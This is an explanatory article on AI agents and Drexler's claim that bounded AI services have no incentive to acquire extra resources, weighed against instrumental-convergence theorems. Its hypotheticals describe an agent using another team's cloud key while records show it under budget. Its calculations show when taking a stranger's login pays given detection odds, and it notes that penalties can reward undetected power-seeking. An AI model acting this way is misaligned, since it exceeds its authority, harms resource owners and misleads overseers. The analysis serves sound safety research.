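# Resource acquisition and subagent launching by AI agents during long tasks

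## AI services, agents, episodes and resources

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files and opening websites. It keeps going until the job is finished or something stops it. During long jobs, agents sometimes engage in resource acquisition, which means getting things that nobody assigned to them, such as extra computing power, a password, money or a permission. Agents also start other agents and hand them part of the work. Both behaviours are relevant to Drexler's (2019) proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could take the form of services, which perform limited tasks for clients and so have no use for more resources than the task needs.

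### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model can only take in text and produce more text, in small pieces called tokens. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in ordinary software called a harness. The harness sends the model an instruction and a list of available actions, such as running a command. When the model's output contains one of those actions, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model produces another action based on that result, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or tokens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, credits this loop to early systems such as ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with actions and observations.

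Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix an online shop whose order page shows the wrong dates. The agent searches the code for the word "date" and gets a list of files. It opens the most likely one, finds that the code ignores time zones, and changes two lines. It then runs the shop's automated tests, and one fails because another page relied on the old behaviour. Because of that failure, the agent edits the second page too, without being told to look at it. It runs the tests again, they all pass, and it writes a short report for the programmer.

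An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from when it receives the instruction to when it stops. The episode described above might take a few minutes.

Language models get their general knowledge by learning to predict text, but much of their skill as agents comes from a later stage of training called reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a task, such as a programming problem with tests attached, and has it attempt the task several times, starting fresh each time. A program or another model then gives each episode a single score. If three of eight attempts pass the tests and earn a 1 while the other five earn a 0, the average is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. In the simplest version of the method, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make every action in the successful episodes somewhat more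 likely in similar situations, and every action in the failed ones somewhat less likely. Because the score applies to the whole episode, an action can become more likely simply because it occurred in episodes that went well, whether or not the developer intended to encourage it. Programming and mathematics suit this kind of training because a computer can easily check the answers, as the research group Epoch AI points out. The method is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or takes a long time to become clear, such as picking a new research direction.

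### What an agent can reach and what it may use

The action space is everything an agent can do during an episode, and it varies widely between systems. A model asked to translate a letter from Portuguese into English, for example, receives one text and returns one text. It gets no intermediate results to react to, and its only action is to write text for the client. The company running the system has already decided which computer does the work and how long the output can be.

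An agent might spend a working day moving a company's website to a new database, using a machine with a shell and an internet connection. A shell is a program that executes typed commands, and the agent can use it to write and run any program. This makes the action space open, meaning that nobody could list all the possible actions beforehand. The agent can download software, log in to other machines, start a process that runs for hours in the background, or ask a cloud provider for a faster server. It gets the result of every step, so an obstacle in the third hour can change what it does in the fourth.

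Many agents fall between the two. Zhu and Cai describe systems in which the agent can only make structured requests, each naming an operation and its details. The receiving software can check who sent a request, reject it if it is malformed, and keep a record of it. These checks are much harder to apply when an agent performs the same operation through a general-purpose interface, such as a mouse and keyboard.

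A resource is anything that widens what an agent can do. Examples include compute (processing power, which companies often rent by the hour), money, permissions, network access, the work of other agents, and credentials. A credential is a password, key or similar code that generally lets anyone who presents it use a system.

Because of that last fact, an agent may be able to do things it isn't allowed to do. Suppose the agent moving the website finds the password to an administrator's account in an old configuration file. Using the account would let it finish sooner, and the company has neither mentioned the account nor forbidden its use. Whether the agent may log in depends on its authority, meaning what the person or organisation that assigned the task has allowed. Authority need not match ability. Zhu and Cai note that a weak model can hold broad credentials, while a model that reasons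 well may have no authority to act at all. In practice, instructions leave a lot out. Most clients wouldn't mind if the agent installed a free software package that the new database needs, but would object if it rented a server on the company's credit card. An agent overreaches when it knowingly exceeds its authority. The definition includes "knowingly" because an agent can also exceed its authority without realising it when the limits are unclear.

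Developers often limit what an agent can reach by running it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from other systems. In a well-built sandbox, a command to contact an outside machine fails, whatever the agent was trying to do. If developers only instruct the agent not to contact outside machines, the connection remains available and they rely on the agent to comply. A sandbox still depends on people to configure it correctly.

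A subagent is an agent that another agent launches to do part of its task. Some harnesses provide a standard action for launching subagents, and an agent with a shell and access to a model may be able to start one with a command. Each subagent runs its own loop and uses its own compute.

### How long agents work in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI agents, the "50% time horizon", describes the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. People often mistake it for how long an agent can work alone, a reading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against. Agents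 are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR published its newest results, from tests of publicly available models, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The test suite now includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes the figure from The Information. The length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR could not have measured this reliably with its previous suite, on which it had marked anything above 16 hours as unreliable. The new figure is also fairly rough, because most of the human times in the enlarged suite are estimates.

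Each doubling of the time horizon also does not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than the step from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Figures from ordinary work are much lower than those from benchmarks. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The writer and investor Ramez Naam applied a stricter standard of 80% success to data from inside OpenAI and Google. By Faisal's account of his figures, the horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important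 Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Part of the explanation is that METR built its original tasks to be self-contained and automatically checkable. Real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and assessing the result often takes judgment. METR's new suite includes a few tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

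All of these figures measure how often agents succeed. For resource acquisition, how long an agent keeps acting and how closely people monitor it matter at least as much, because an agent that fails at a two-day task has still had shell access for two days.

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026), from the business software company Salesforce, gives the clearest account of a very long episode. An agent reproduced a published result in reinforcement learning over ten days, with a person attending once a day. No language model can hold ten days of activity in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once, so the harness kept the agent's plans and findings in files. A timer started the main agent 211 times. Each time, the agent read the files, decided what to do next, wrote down its conclusions and stopped. It delegated most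 of the work to other agents, in 438 sessions. It referred 25 matters to the person in charge, and nine decisions were for that person alone. The project used 2,215 of its permitted 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models). The paper uses "episode" for the span of a single context window, but on the broader definition, from instruction to stop, the whole ten days were one episode. The paper presents the project as proof that such work is possible, but a single deployment can't show how often similar attempts would succeed.

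Shorter episodes with light supervision are already routine at the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's researchers use agents throughout the day and often run several at once. By mid-August they were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026). People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results, but a researcher running several agents at once can hardly follow every command they run.

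### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler made his proposal in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, before language-model agents of this kind came into use. He started from how people develop and use AI systems, whereas studies of superintelligence had typically imagined a single rational agent that chooses whatever best serves its goals. On his view, general capability can come from a large and growing range of services, each focused on a task, including the service of developing new services. He called the result comprehensive AI services. Agents are one class of product within it, but progress does not depend on building one agent with open-ended goals. His example of a service that could be both safe and superintelligent is language translation. A service in this sense typically has bounds on its results, resources and time. The bounded-resource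 condition is the claim that it therefore has no reason to acquire more resources.

Translation easily meets the condition. The Salesforce project is harder to classify. It had a client, a defined result and a compute cap that it stayed within, so it could fairly be called a service. But it also involved running code and directing other agents for ten days, mostly unobserved. It is unclear whether a bounded task still leaves an agent with no reason to acquire more resources when the episode is long and the agent can do almost anything a computer allows.

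## What the bounded-resource condition says

Drexler's claim about resources is a response to an older argument about goals. Drexler recounts a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that a narrow goal can call for an enormous subgoal. For example, a system with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources and self-preservation, because these are useful for reaching almost any goal. This argument is called instrumental convergence.

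Drexler accepts the argument for some goals but denies that it applies to services. He writes that services are typically optimised to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and that pursuing Bostrom's subgoals would make them perform worse. He adds that the organisations or AI agents employing those services may well pursue such subgoals. For example, a company can seek more computing power even if none of the services it runs does.

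### The argument in steps

Drexler makes his case across several chapters. He presents the services model both as a description of how people already build AI applications and as a recommendation to keep building them that way. In the list below, "practice" marks a description of how AI development works, "design" a requirement that developers must meet, and "theory" a general claim about intelligence and goals.

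1. **Practice:** A service performs a task for a client, and such tasks typically have limits on results, resources and time.
2. **Theory:** More or less any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal, so even a superintelligent system can work on a limited task. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
3. **Design:** The system's objective gives value only to results within the task's limits in space, time and scope.
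4. **Design:** The objective counts resource use and effects outside the task as costs.
5. **Practice:** Competition, and optimisation during development, remove spending that does not improve the results.
6. **Practice, and partly a forecast:** Reinforcement learning can produce services of this kind, even when it trains a whole system end to end from a reward signal.

Such a system would gain no net benefit from acquiring more resources than the task needs, and would waste some of what it has.

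Peter McCluskey, who has written several commentaries on Drexler's proposal, explains that "bounded" refers to which parts of the world an objective covers, not to a limit on the score. A system whose score could never exceed 100 might still have an objective that depended on the state of the whole planet in 500 years. A translation system's objective depends on one piece of text, and nothing that happens afterwards can change its score. Drexler infers that remote and long-term effects have no value for such a system, which removes any reason to acquire resources for future tasks.

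A limit of this kind does not remove the reason to get resources that would help with the present task. For that, Drexler relies on costs. He gives no formula, but his description amounts to scoring each possible plan as

score = V − λC − μE

where V is the value of the result, C is the amount of resources used, E is the harm done outside the task, and λ and μ are weights that the developer chooses. Suppose two plans produce equally good translations, but one takes 4 minutes of computing and the other takes 40. With any positive λ the 4-minute plan scores higher, and a more powerful optimiser will find it more reliably. This is why Drexler thinks that stronger optimisation can make a system safer. His comparison is with vehicles: a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record.

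If the larger plan also gives a better result, the choice depends on the weights. Drexler notes that the weight on computing need not match its market price, so developers can set it higher to shape the system. He calls these conditions natural for AI services, but developers have to build them in. The simple pass-or-fail scoring used to train coding agents has no cost terms, so λ and μ are both zero in the formula.

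The premise about competition is also narrow. Drexler argues that competitive systems have to deliver results with limited time and resources, and that pressure to reduce model size, training time and running costs will eliminate activity unrelated to the task. He allows that a service trained this way might do things nobody knows about, but says that those things will not be both costly and irrelevant to its external objectives. That rules out an agent renting a hundred servers for no purpose, but not one renting a single server because the job would otherwise finish late, since that expense is relevant. Competition also mainly limits costs that the provider pays, so it does little to discourage an agent from using computing power billed to someone else.

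General-purpose language models have made part of this argument outdated. In 2019 Drexler expected efficiency to remove abilities that a task did not need, so that a good translation system would never be able to plan a vehicle's route. Today the same model can do both, and it is limited to translation mostly by the instruction it receives and the actions its developer makes available.

Drexler argues that reinforcement learning is compatible with services. End-to-end training produces what he calls black-box systems, whose parts do not correspond to recognisable subtasks. He doubts that anyone would train a single system this way to hold conversations, drive cars and do research. He expects broad systems to combine focused components, with reinforcement learning improving each one. He also distinguishes the reward used in training from the trained system's goals, since the reward is a signal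 for adjusting the system and the system need not seek it.

Reinforcement learning does not itself supply these limits. Drexler describes a dangerous case in which somebody gives a system driven by reinforcement learning full access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on falling prices and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. The training method is the same as for a harmless service, but the objective has no upper limit and no penalty for damage.

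### Four meanings of "bounded resources"

The phrase can cover several things, as a business trip shows. An employer gives an employee a budget of €500 (an allotment), and she spends €430 (her actual use). She gains nothing by spending more, so she has no incentive to. The company card stops working at €500 (enforcement). Each of these facts can hold without the others. For example, the card might have no limit, or she might have a reason to spend more because she needs a taxi after the card stops working.

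The bounded-resource condition has the same four readings, and Drexler's report contains support for each:

- **Allotment:** The client grants a fixed amount. Drexler says that conventional objectives come with allocated resources, along with a purpose, a scope of action and permissible side effects. He treats supplying a service with what it needs as a separate task.
- **Use:** The service stays within that amount. This is the plainest meaning of delivering results "with bounded resources".
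- **Incentive:** The objective gives the service no reason to exceed the amount. Drexler needs this reading to answer Bostrom, because instrumental convergence is an argument about what an agent has reason to do.
- **Enforcement:** The service cannot exceed the amount. Drexler describes controls at a system's boundaries, where developers can restrict the information and computing power that go in.

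Evidence for one reading may not support another. The ten-day Salesforce project stayed within its compute cap, which supports the use reading for that project. Staying within the cap doesn't show that the agents wouldn't have benefited from more compute or couldn't have obtained it.

### Three cases

A translation system, a coding agent that asks for more computing power and a coding agent that helps itself to some give different results:

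| Reading | Translation system | Agent that asks for a larger quota | Agent that uses a key it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allotment | Holds | Holds, and the client may raise the amount | Holds, but the agent goes around it |
| Use | Holds | Holds as long as the agent waits for an answer | Fails once the other account's compute counts |
| Incentive | Holds | Depends on whether "no reason for more" includes asking | Fails unless the objective charges enough for using the other account |
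| Enforcement | Holds | Can hold | Fails |

Translation is Drexler's favourite example. He says that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, and that more intelligence would not widen that goal. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his report describes a hypothetical superintelligent Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns but is still just a translation app.

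The translation example is persuasive partly because every reading of the condition holds at once, but this also makes it a poor test of the incentive reading. A translation system of this kind can only return text. Even if training had somehow given it an incentive to acquire more computing power, it would have no way to rent a server. Its good behaviour could come from its objective or from its lack of other options. Drexler points out that such systems are not agents in the usual sense, and he leaves open how many other tasks resemble translation.

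In the second case, a coding agent has 100 GPU-hours to improve a bank's fraud-detection model. After 80 hours, it estimates that the whole job will take 130, so it asks the client for 30 more and waits. The agent has not exceeded its limit, but it needs the extra hours to deliver what the client ordered. This contradicts the condition if the condition means that a service has no use for more resources. The case is consistent with a weaker version, in which a service has no reason to exceed what the client has granted.

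*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), which proposes a general framework for software agents, treats requests like this as a normal part of an agent's work. It defines an agent as something that pursues a goal under limits on information, resources, authority and time. The agent copes with those limits by, among other things, keeping to a budget and referring matters to a human supervisor. The framework draws on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that real decision-makers cannot work out the best possible plan and settle for one that seems adequate. An agent of this kind has limited resources but might do better with more, so the framework supports the allotment reading and leaves the incentive reading open.

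Asking also gives the agent some influence over its own limit. Drexler discusses a similar problem with AI advisers. If developers optimise an adviser for the results it brings about, the adviser benefits from making its advice hard to refuse. His remedy is to judge advice by how good the result would be if the client accepted it, so the chance of acceptance no longer matters. Under that rule, the coding agent's score for its request would depend on what 30 more hours would achieve, and the agent would gain nothing by pressuring the client to approve them.

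In the third case, the agent finds a key to another team's cloud account in a configuration file and, without asking, runs the remaining 50 hours of work there. The client's records show 80 of 100 hours used, so the job appears to have finished under budget, although it took 130 hours. Part of the difficulty is that a key has no natural unit of measurement, so an agent can use less compute than its allotment and still acquire something outside its assignment.

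The cost terms in the objective may not deter the agent from using the key. If they cover only the client's own bill, using the key makes the job cheaper and faster, so the agent scores better by using it. Drexler's requirement to charge for effects outside the task would cover the other team's loss if the developers included such losses and gave them enough weight. Enforcement also failed, because the key worked. Whether the agent overreached depends on whether it knew that the account was off limits.

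Drexler writes that AI systems typically acquire resources by providing competitive services, "or disservices such as theft or fraud". He is describing the economy as a whole, in which he expects resources to flow to successful systems even if no single service tries to accumulate them. He does not discuss a service that steals to finish a limited task.

### The claim restated in 2025 and 2026

Drexler has returned to the incentive claim now that language-model agents are in wide use. His November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) starts by observing that every intelligence people had known before AI came from biological evolution. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026), his January summary of two years of essays, develops the thought. Organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so people expect intelligence to come with a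 drive to survive. But developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks. A model can reason about goals and act on them, but Drexler regards this as learned behaviour prompted by context, with no lasting goal behind it. He concedes that the title of the 2025 essay leaves out important qualifiers.

The 2026 essay gives the shortest version of the claim about resources, that optimisation means "minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption". Drexler is writing about assignments that must be finished on time and within a budget, and for those the claim restates the requirement that the objective penalise resource use. Like that requirement, it is weak when the agent can reach resources that the budget doesn't count. The claim can't be true of optimisation in general, because an objective of selling as many cars as possible, with no penalty for advertising costs, rewards unlimited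 spending.

He accepts that analyses of instrumental convergence are "often correct given their conditions". He agrees that systems that persistently pursued unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving themselves, and might get around constraints. But he disputes that high capability brings those conditions with it. He thinks they depend on design choices and on how people structure tasks, and he expects organisational structure to supply many of the limits.

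The condition therefore applies only to systems that meet certain requirements, and calling a product a service doesn't mean it meets them. Drexler lists several risks that remain, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. A coding agent that passes its tests by using someone else's key could be an example. Drexler treats these risks as engineering and governance problems, and denies that capability makes them inevitable.

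### Where services end

McCluskey finds the incentive claim convincing for simple systems. He describes a deployed neural network's task as only outputting particular numbers, and each training step as only applying a fixed procedure to improve the network slightly. Designers use steps like these to build cars that drive better than people, and he says they can prove to their own satisfaction that such a car will never try to buy extra computing power.

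A car, like translation, is a favourable case because the designers can rely on the limits of what its software can do as well as on its objective. The software can steer, brake and accelerate, but it has no general way to open an account with a cloud provider. McCluskey says he lacks the expertise to apply his reasoning to more complex systems, such as those that mix neural networks with reinforcement learning. He is confident that general-purpose superhuman AI could in principle consist entirely of bounded parts, but unsure how practical this would be compared with a more unified agent that has broader goals.

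He explores the boundary by imagining a pizza company. At first he makes every decision himself and hires cooks to follow his recipe exactly. He could keep that up with a few hundred employees, although supervising them would take most of his attention. With thousands, he would have to delegate. He would want employees to share a vision of how to balance taste against health, and would let them decide whom to hire and how to learn new skills. He would still strictly limit spending on long-term development if he thought it might exceed a few per cent of the company's resources. Even so, he says, such a company stretches the boundaries of what he would call a service. If he went further and simply invested in many companies, rewarding them for future profits, he would clearly violate the constraints Drexler wants.

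The cost of supervision makes the company less like a service, even though the owner doesn't want to create something with goals of its own. McCluskey expects the same cost to tempt people to give AI systems more discretion. Drexler accepts that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. A business that tells a coding agent to move its website to a new database is delegating much as the pizza owner does with his thousands of employees. It specifies the result it wants and leaves the agent to work out which means are acceptable.

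## Why a task with an end can still reward getting more resources

Minsky gives the example of a system that turns everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. This is a problem for the incentive reading because a game of chess ends. The system has no use for the machinery after the last move, but until then, extra computing power lets it examine more positions, which usually leads to better moves.

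In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recall a second example of Minsky's. A machine has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and consumes the Earth to build supercomputers that can search for a proof faster. A proof is either correct or not, so the task ends once the machine has a correct one. Extra computing power is still useful because it raises the chance of finding one. Coding tasks with automated tests are similar, since the tests either pass or fail.

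### The instrumental convergence thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the general argument before Bostrom named it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates it with a chess robot that values only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot would benefit from faster computers and money for chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against theft, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

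His robot has an endless goal, since there is always another game to win. Bostrom considers the goal of making 32 paperclips, which looks completely bounded. After making them, the agent could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if using more resources has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

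This assumes that the agent loses nothing by getting more resources. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each check has a 90% chance of finding and fixing it. If success is worth 1, the first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If the agent loses 0.001 for each check, it checks once and stops. So for a bounded task, even a small loss can rule out unlimited acquisition, which is much of what Drexler's argument requires. It doesn't rule out a single acquisition that makes a large difference.

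Omohundro also expects his robot to use resources efficiently, for instance by improving its search algorithms, but an efficient robot can still benefit from acquiring more. If it halves the computing needed for each move, it can look further ahead on the same machine, and it would still play better with a second one. Drexler's later statement that optimisation means minimising resource consumption describes only the efficient use of resources.

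### What the theorems prove about finite tasks

Several researchers have formalized the argument, and the theorems most relevant to tasks that end come from Benson-Tilsen and Soares. In their model, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent's resources determine which actions it can take in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent chooses the finite sequence of actions with the highest score, carries it out, and halts. The score depends only on the state of the world at the end.

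Now suppose that the agent's score doesn't depend on what happens in one of the regions, that the agent can recover whatever it spends on taking resources from there, and that those resources would let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then includes taking resources from that region. The coding agent that found a key to another team's cloud account roughly fits this description if its score ignores that team's losses. The reasoning applies even though the agent's job has an end.

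Another theorem covers an agent whose score does depend on the region. If the state of the region can change the score by at most Δu, every optimal plan still takes the resources as long as they improve the result elsewhere by more than Δu. If the other team's account affects the score enough, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may have reason to leave the account alone.

These proofs assume an agent that always finds the best plan, which would require it to be more or less omniscient. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can't be used to predict when a real agent, with limited knowledge and computing power, would start to behave this way. They also assume that extra resources never harm the agent, but using somebody else's key could get an agent shut down.

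*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) represents a task as a decision tree, a branching diagram with a finite number of choices and chance events, and gives values only to the final outcomes. In Tarsney's strongest sense of power, one position gives more power than another if it lets the agent shift the odds further in every direction. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then almost certainly choose the more powerful position, and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute can give this kind of power, though he says this involves quite a bit of idealisation. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the agent's options often can't be ranked by power. Predicting its choice then requires knowing its goals.

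*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems that several later papers build on, but they are harder to apply to tasks that end, because the agent in them moves between a finite number of states for ever, collecting a reward in each. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3, so having options is valuable on average. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if we take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the choice with more options as favour the alternative.

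Developers typically reward a coding agent for finishing a job, though, rather than shuffling rewards. A reward function that gives the whole reward for reaching one particular state can be an exception to "most". Turner and colleagues also only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and the conjecture concerns agents that give the distant future almost as much weight as the present. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later work that extends the theorems to some agents that aren't optimal and some that learn their own goals.

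Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that showing resources would help with a goal doesn't show that an agent with several goals will pursue those resources. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He also points out that the counting argument depends on how one models the environment. If a designer replaces the single "shut down" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, the same reasoning implies that most agents would go there and stay.

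Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Using someone else's cloud account is far less extreme, and he accepts that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. His bank example also suggests that an agent would hold back if other goals outweighed the benefit, and whether they do depends on the amounts involved.

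### When acquisition pays

Let p₀ be the agent's chance of completing the task with its assigned resources, p₁ its chance with an additional resource, and R the reward for success. Getting the resource costs c. F is the expected penalty, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the agent incurs it. On average, the agent scores better by getting the resource if

(p₁ − p₀) × R > c + F

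The left side is the increase in expected reward. This is the scoring formula implied by Drexler's description, applied to a task that either succeeds or fails.

Suppose an agent's reward for success is 1, and a faster server would raise its chance of success from 0.30 to 0.80 at a cost of 0.05. The expected gain is 0.50, or 0.45 after the cost, so the agent does better by getting the server unless the expected penalty exceeds 0.45. If the client notices only one unauthorised server in ten, the penalty has to be more than 4.5 times the reward for success to deter the agent.

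A milder policy would cancel the reward whenever the client notices. If the client notices with probability q, the agent succeeds and keeps its reward with probability 0.80 × (1 − q). Subtracting the cost of 0.05 and comparing the result with 0.30 shows that the agent does better by getting the server unless q is above about 56%.

Some agents have no incentive to acquire anything. If an agent already succeeds 98% of the time, no resource can add more than 0.02 to its expected reward, so acquiring one isn't worthwhile if doing so takes 0.05 off the reward, even with no extra penalty for acquiring resources. This is often true of translation, because a competent system nearly always finishes with the resources it already has.

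The task has an end and the reward has an upper limit in all these examples. Neither fact determines whether acquisition pays.

### Length and openness

Longer tasks don't always increase the incentive to get more resources. Suppose every step of a job must succeed. Each step succeeds with probability 0.99 using the assigned resources, and an extra resource, such as a second model that checks the work, raises this to 0.995. The chance of finishing n steps is 0.99ⁿ without the extra resource and 0.995ⁿ with it.

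| Steps | Chance of finishing without the resource | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.606 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The gain peaks at about 0.25, near 138 steps, and then shrinks because the agent will probably fail either way. If success is worth 1 and getting the resource subtracts 0.05, getting it is worthwhile at 100 steps as long as the expected penalty is below 0.19. The gain is slightly too small to justify getting the resource at 10 steps and far too small at 1,000.

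If a better resource raised the success rate per step to 0.9999, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps would rise from almost zero to 0.90. Real agents can often go back and repair a failed step, so their chance of finishing a long job is higher than this calculation suggests.

The openness of the action space also affects how often an agent has the opportunity to acquire anything. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of coming across a usable outside resource, such as a working password in a file. Its chance of finding at least one in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% over 10 steps, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. For a translation system that can only return text, the chance is zero however long it runs. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent isn't looking for passwords. An agent that searches for them would probably find one sooner.

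If an agent has completed many short tasks without taking extra resources, that may be because it rarely came across any worth taking.

### Tasks that the assigned resources cannot complete

The incentive is especially clear when p₀ is zero. Suppose a client asks an agent to download records from an archive that requires a login, but doesn't provide one. If using a stranger's login gives an 80% chance of success and takes 0.05 off the agent's score before any penalty, the agent gains by using it unless the expected penalty exceeds 0.75. With the same deduction, even a login with a 10% chance of working is worth trying if the expected penalty is below 0.05. The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply here in their simplest form. The best result without outside resources is failure, so an agent whose score ignores where its resources come from has a reason to take any that make a better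 result possible.

Developers can reduce this incentive by rewarding the agent for stopping and correctly reporting that the task is impossible. Under pass-or-fail scoring, that report earns zero, like any other failure. If it earns 0.4 instead, using the login is only worthwhile when its expected reward after penalties is above 0.4, so the largest expected penalty worth risking falls from 0.75 to 0.35.

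Agents often can't tell whether a task is impossible, and repeated failure should make them less confident that they can finish it with the resources they have. Suppose an agent starts out 90% sure that its assigned resources are sufficient, and that if they are, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. After five failures, it should be only about 22% sure. Outside resources become more attractive as its confidence falls. A long episode leaves time for more failures, so an agent that had little reason to exceed its limits at the start may have a strong reason hours later.

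### What training rewards

The rule describes an ideal agent that knows all the probabilities and weighs every downside, but Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated environments. Reinforcement learning favours whatever occurred in high-scoring episodes, so if the score leaves out a resource's downsides, training gives the agent no reason to avoid them.

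Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. In four attempts it uses another team's server, and three of those succeed. In the other four it uses only its assigned resources, and one succeeds. The average score is 0.5, so each success is 0.5 above average and each failure is 0.5 below. These differences add up to +1 for the attempts that used the server and −1 for the others. Training therefore makes the model more likely to use the server, even though the score depends only on whether the attempt succeeds. If the developer subtracts 0.6 from every attempt that uses the server, the average score for those attempts falls from 0.75 to 0.15. That is below the 0.25 average for the others, so training now discourages using the server.

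The deduction works only if the developer notices when the model uses the server. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising visible power-seeking could reward power-seeking that is discreet or that happens in situations nobody monitors closely. In the example, an attempt that used the server without leaving a trace would keep its full score. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which language models trained to maximise a game's score took the most power-seeking actions.

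Sometimes the training environment contains no outside resources. The agent never earns a reward for using one, so the rule is a poor guide to what it will do when it first finds a password. Its behaviour depends on what it has learned elsewhere, including from human writing about right and wrong. Thorstad finds this reassuring. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an outrageous plan in a short conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that has failed for six hours and then finds a password that its instructions don't mention.

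### Putting a price on other people's resources

Drexler replies that the objective should include the missing costs. He adds that charging for computing can also limit harmful schemes, because elaborate plans take computing to work out. Under the rule, high enough costs do remove the incentive, but it is hard to set costs for resources that belong to other people.

When the action space is open, developers can't list in advance everything the agent might find or know what each item is worth to its owner. Using another team's idle server for fifty hours may barely affect that team, but using it for the same amount of time just before a deadline could seriously disrupt its work. The agent may be unable to tell which situation it is in. Very high penalties for using anything unfamiliar would protect the owners, but they would also discourage the agent from installing a free software package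 that the client would have approved.

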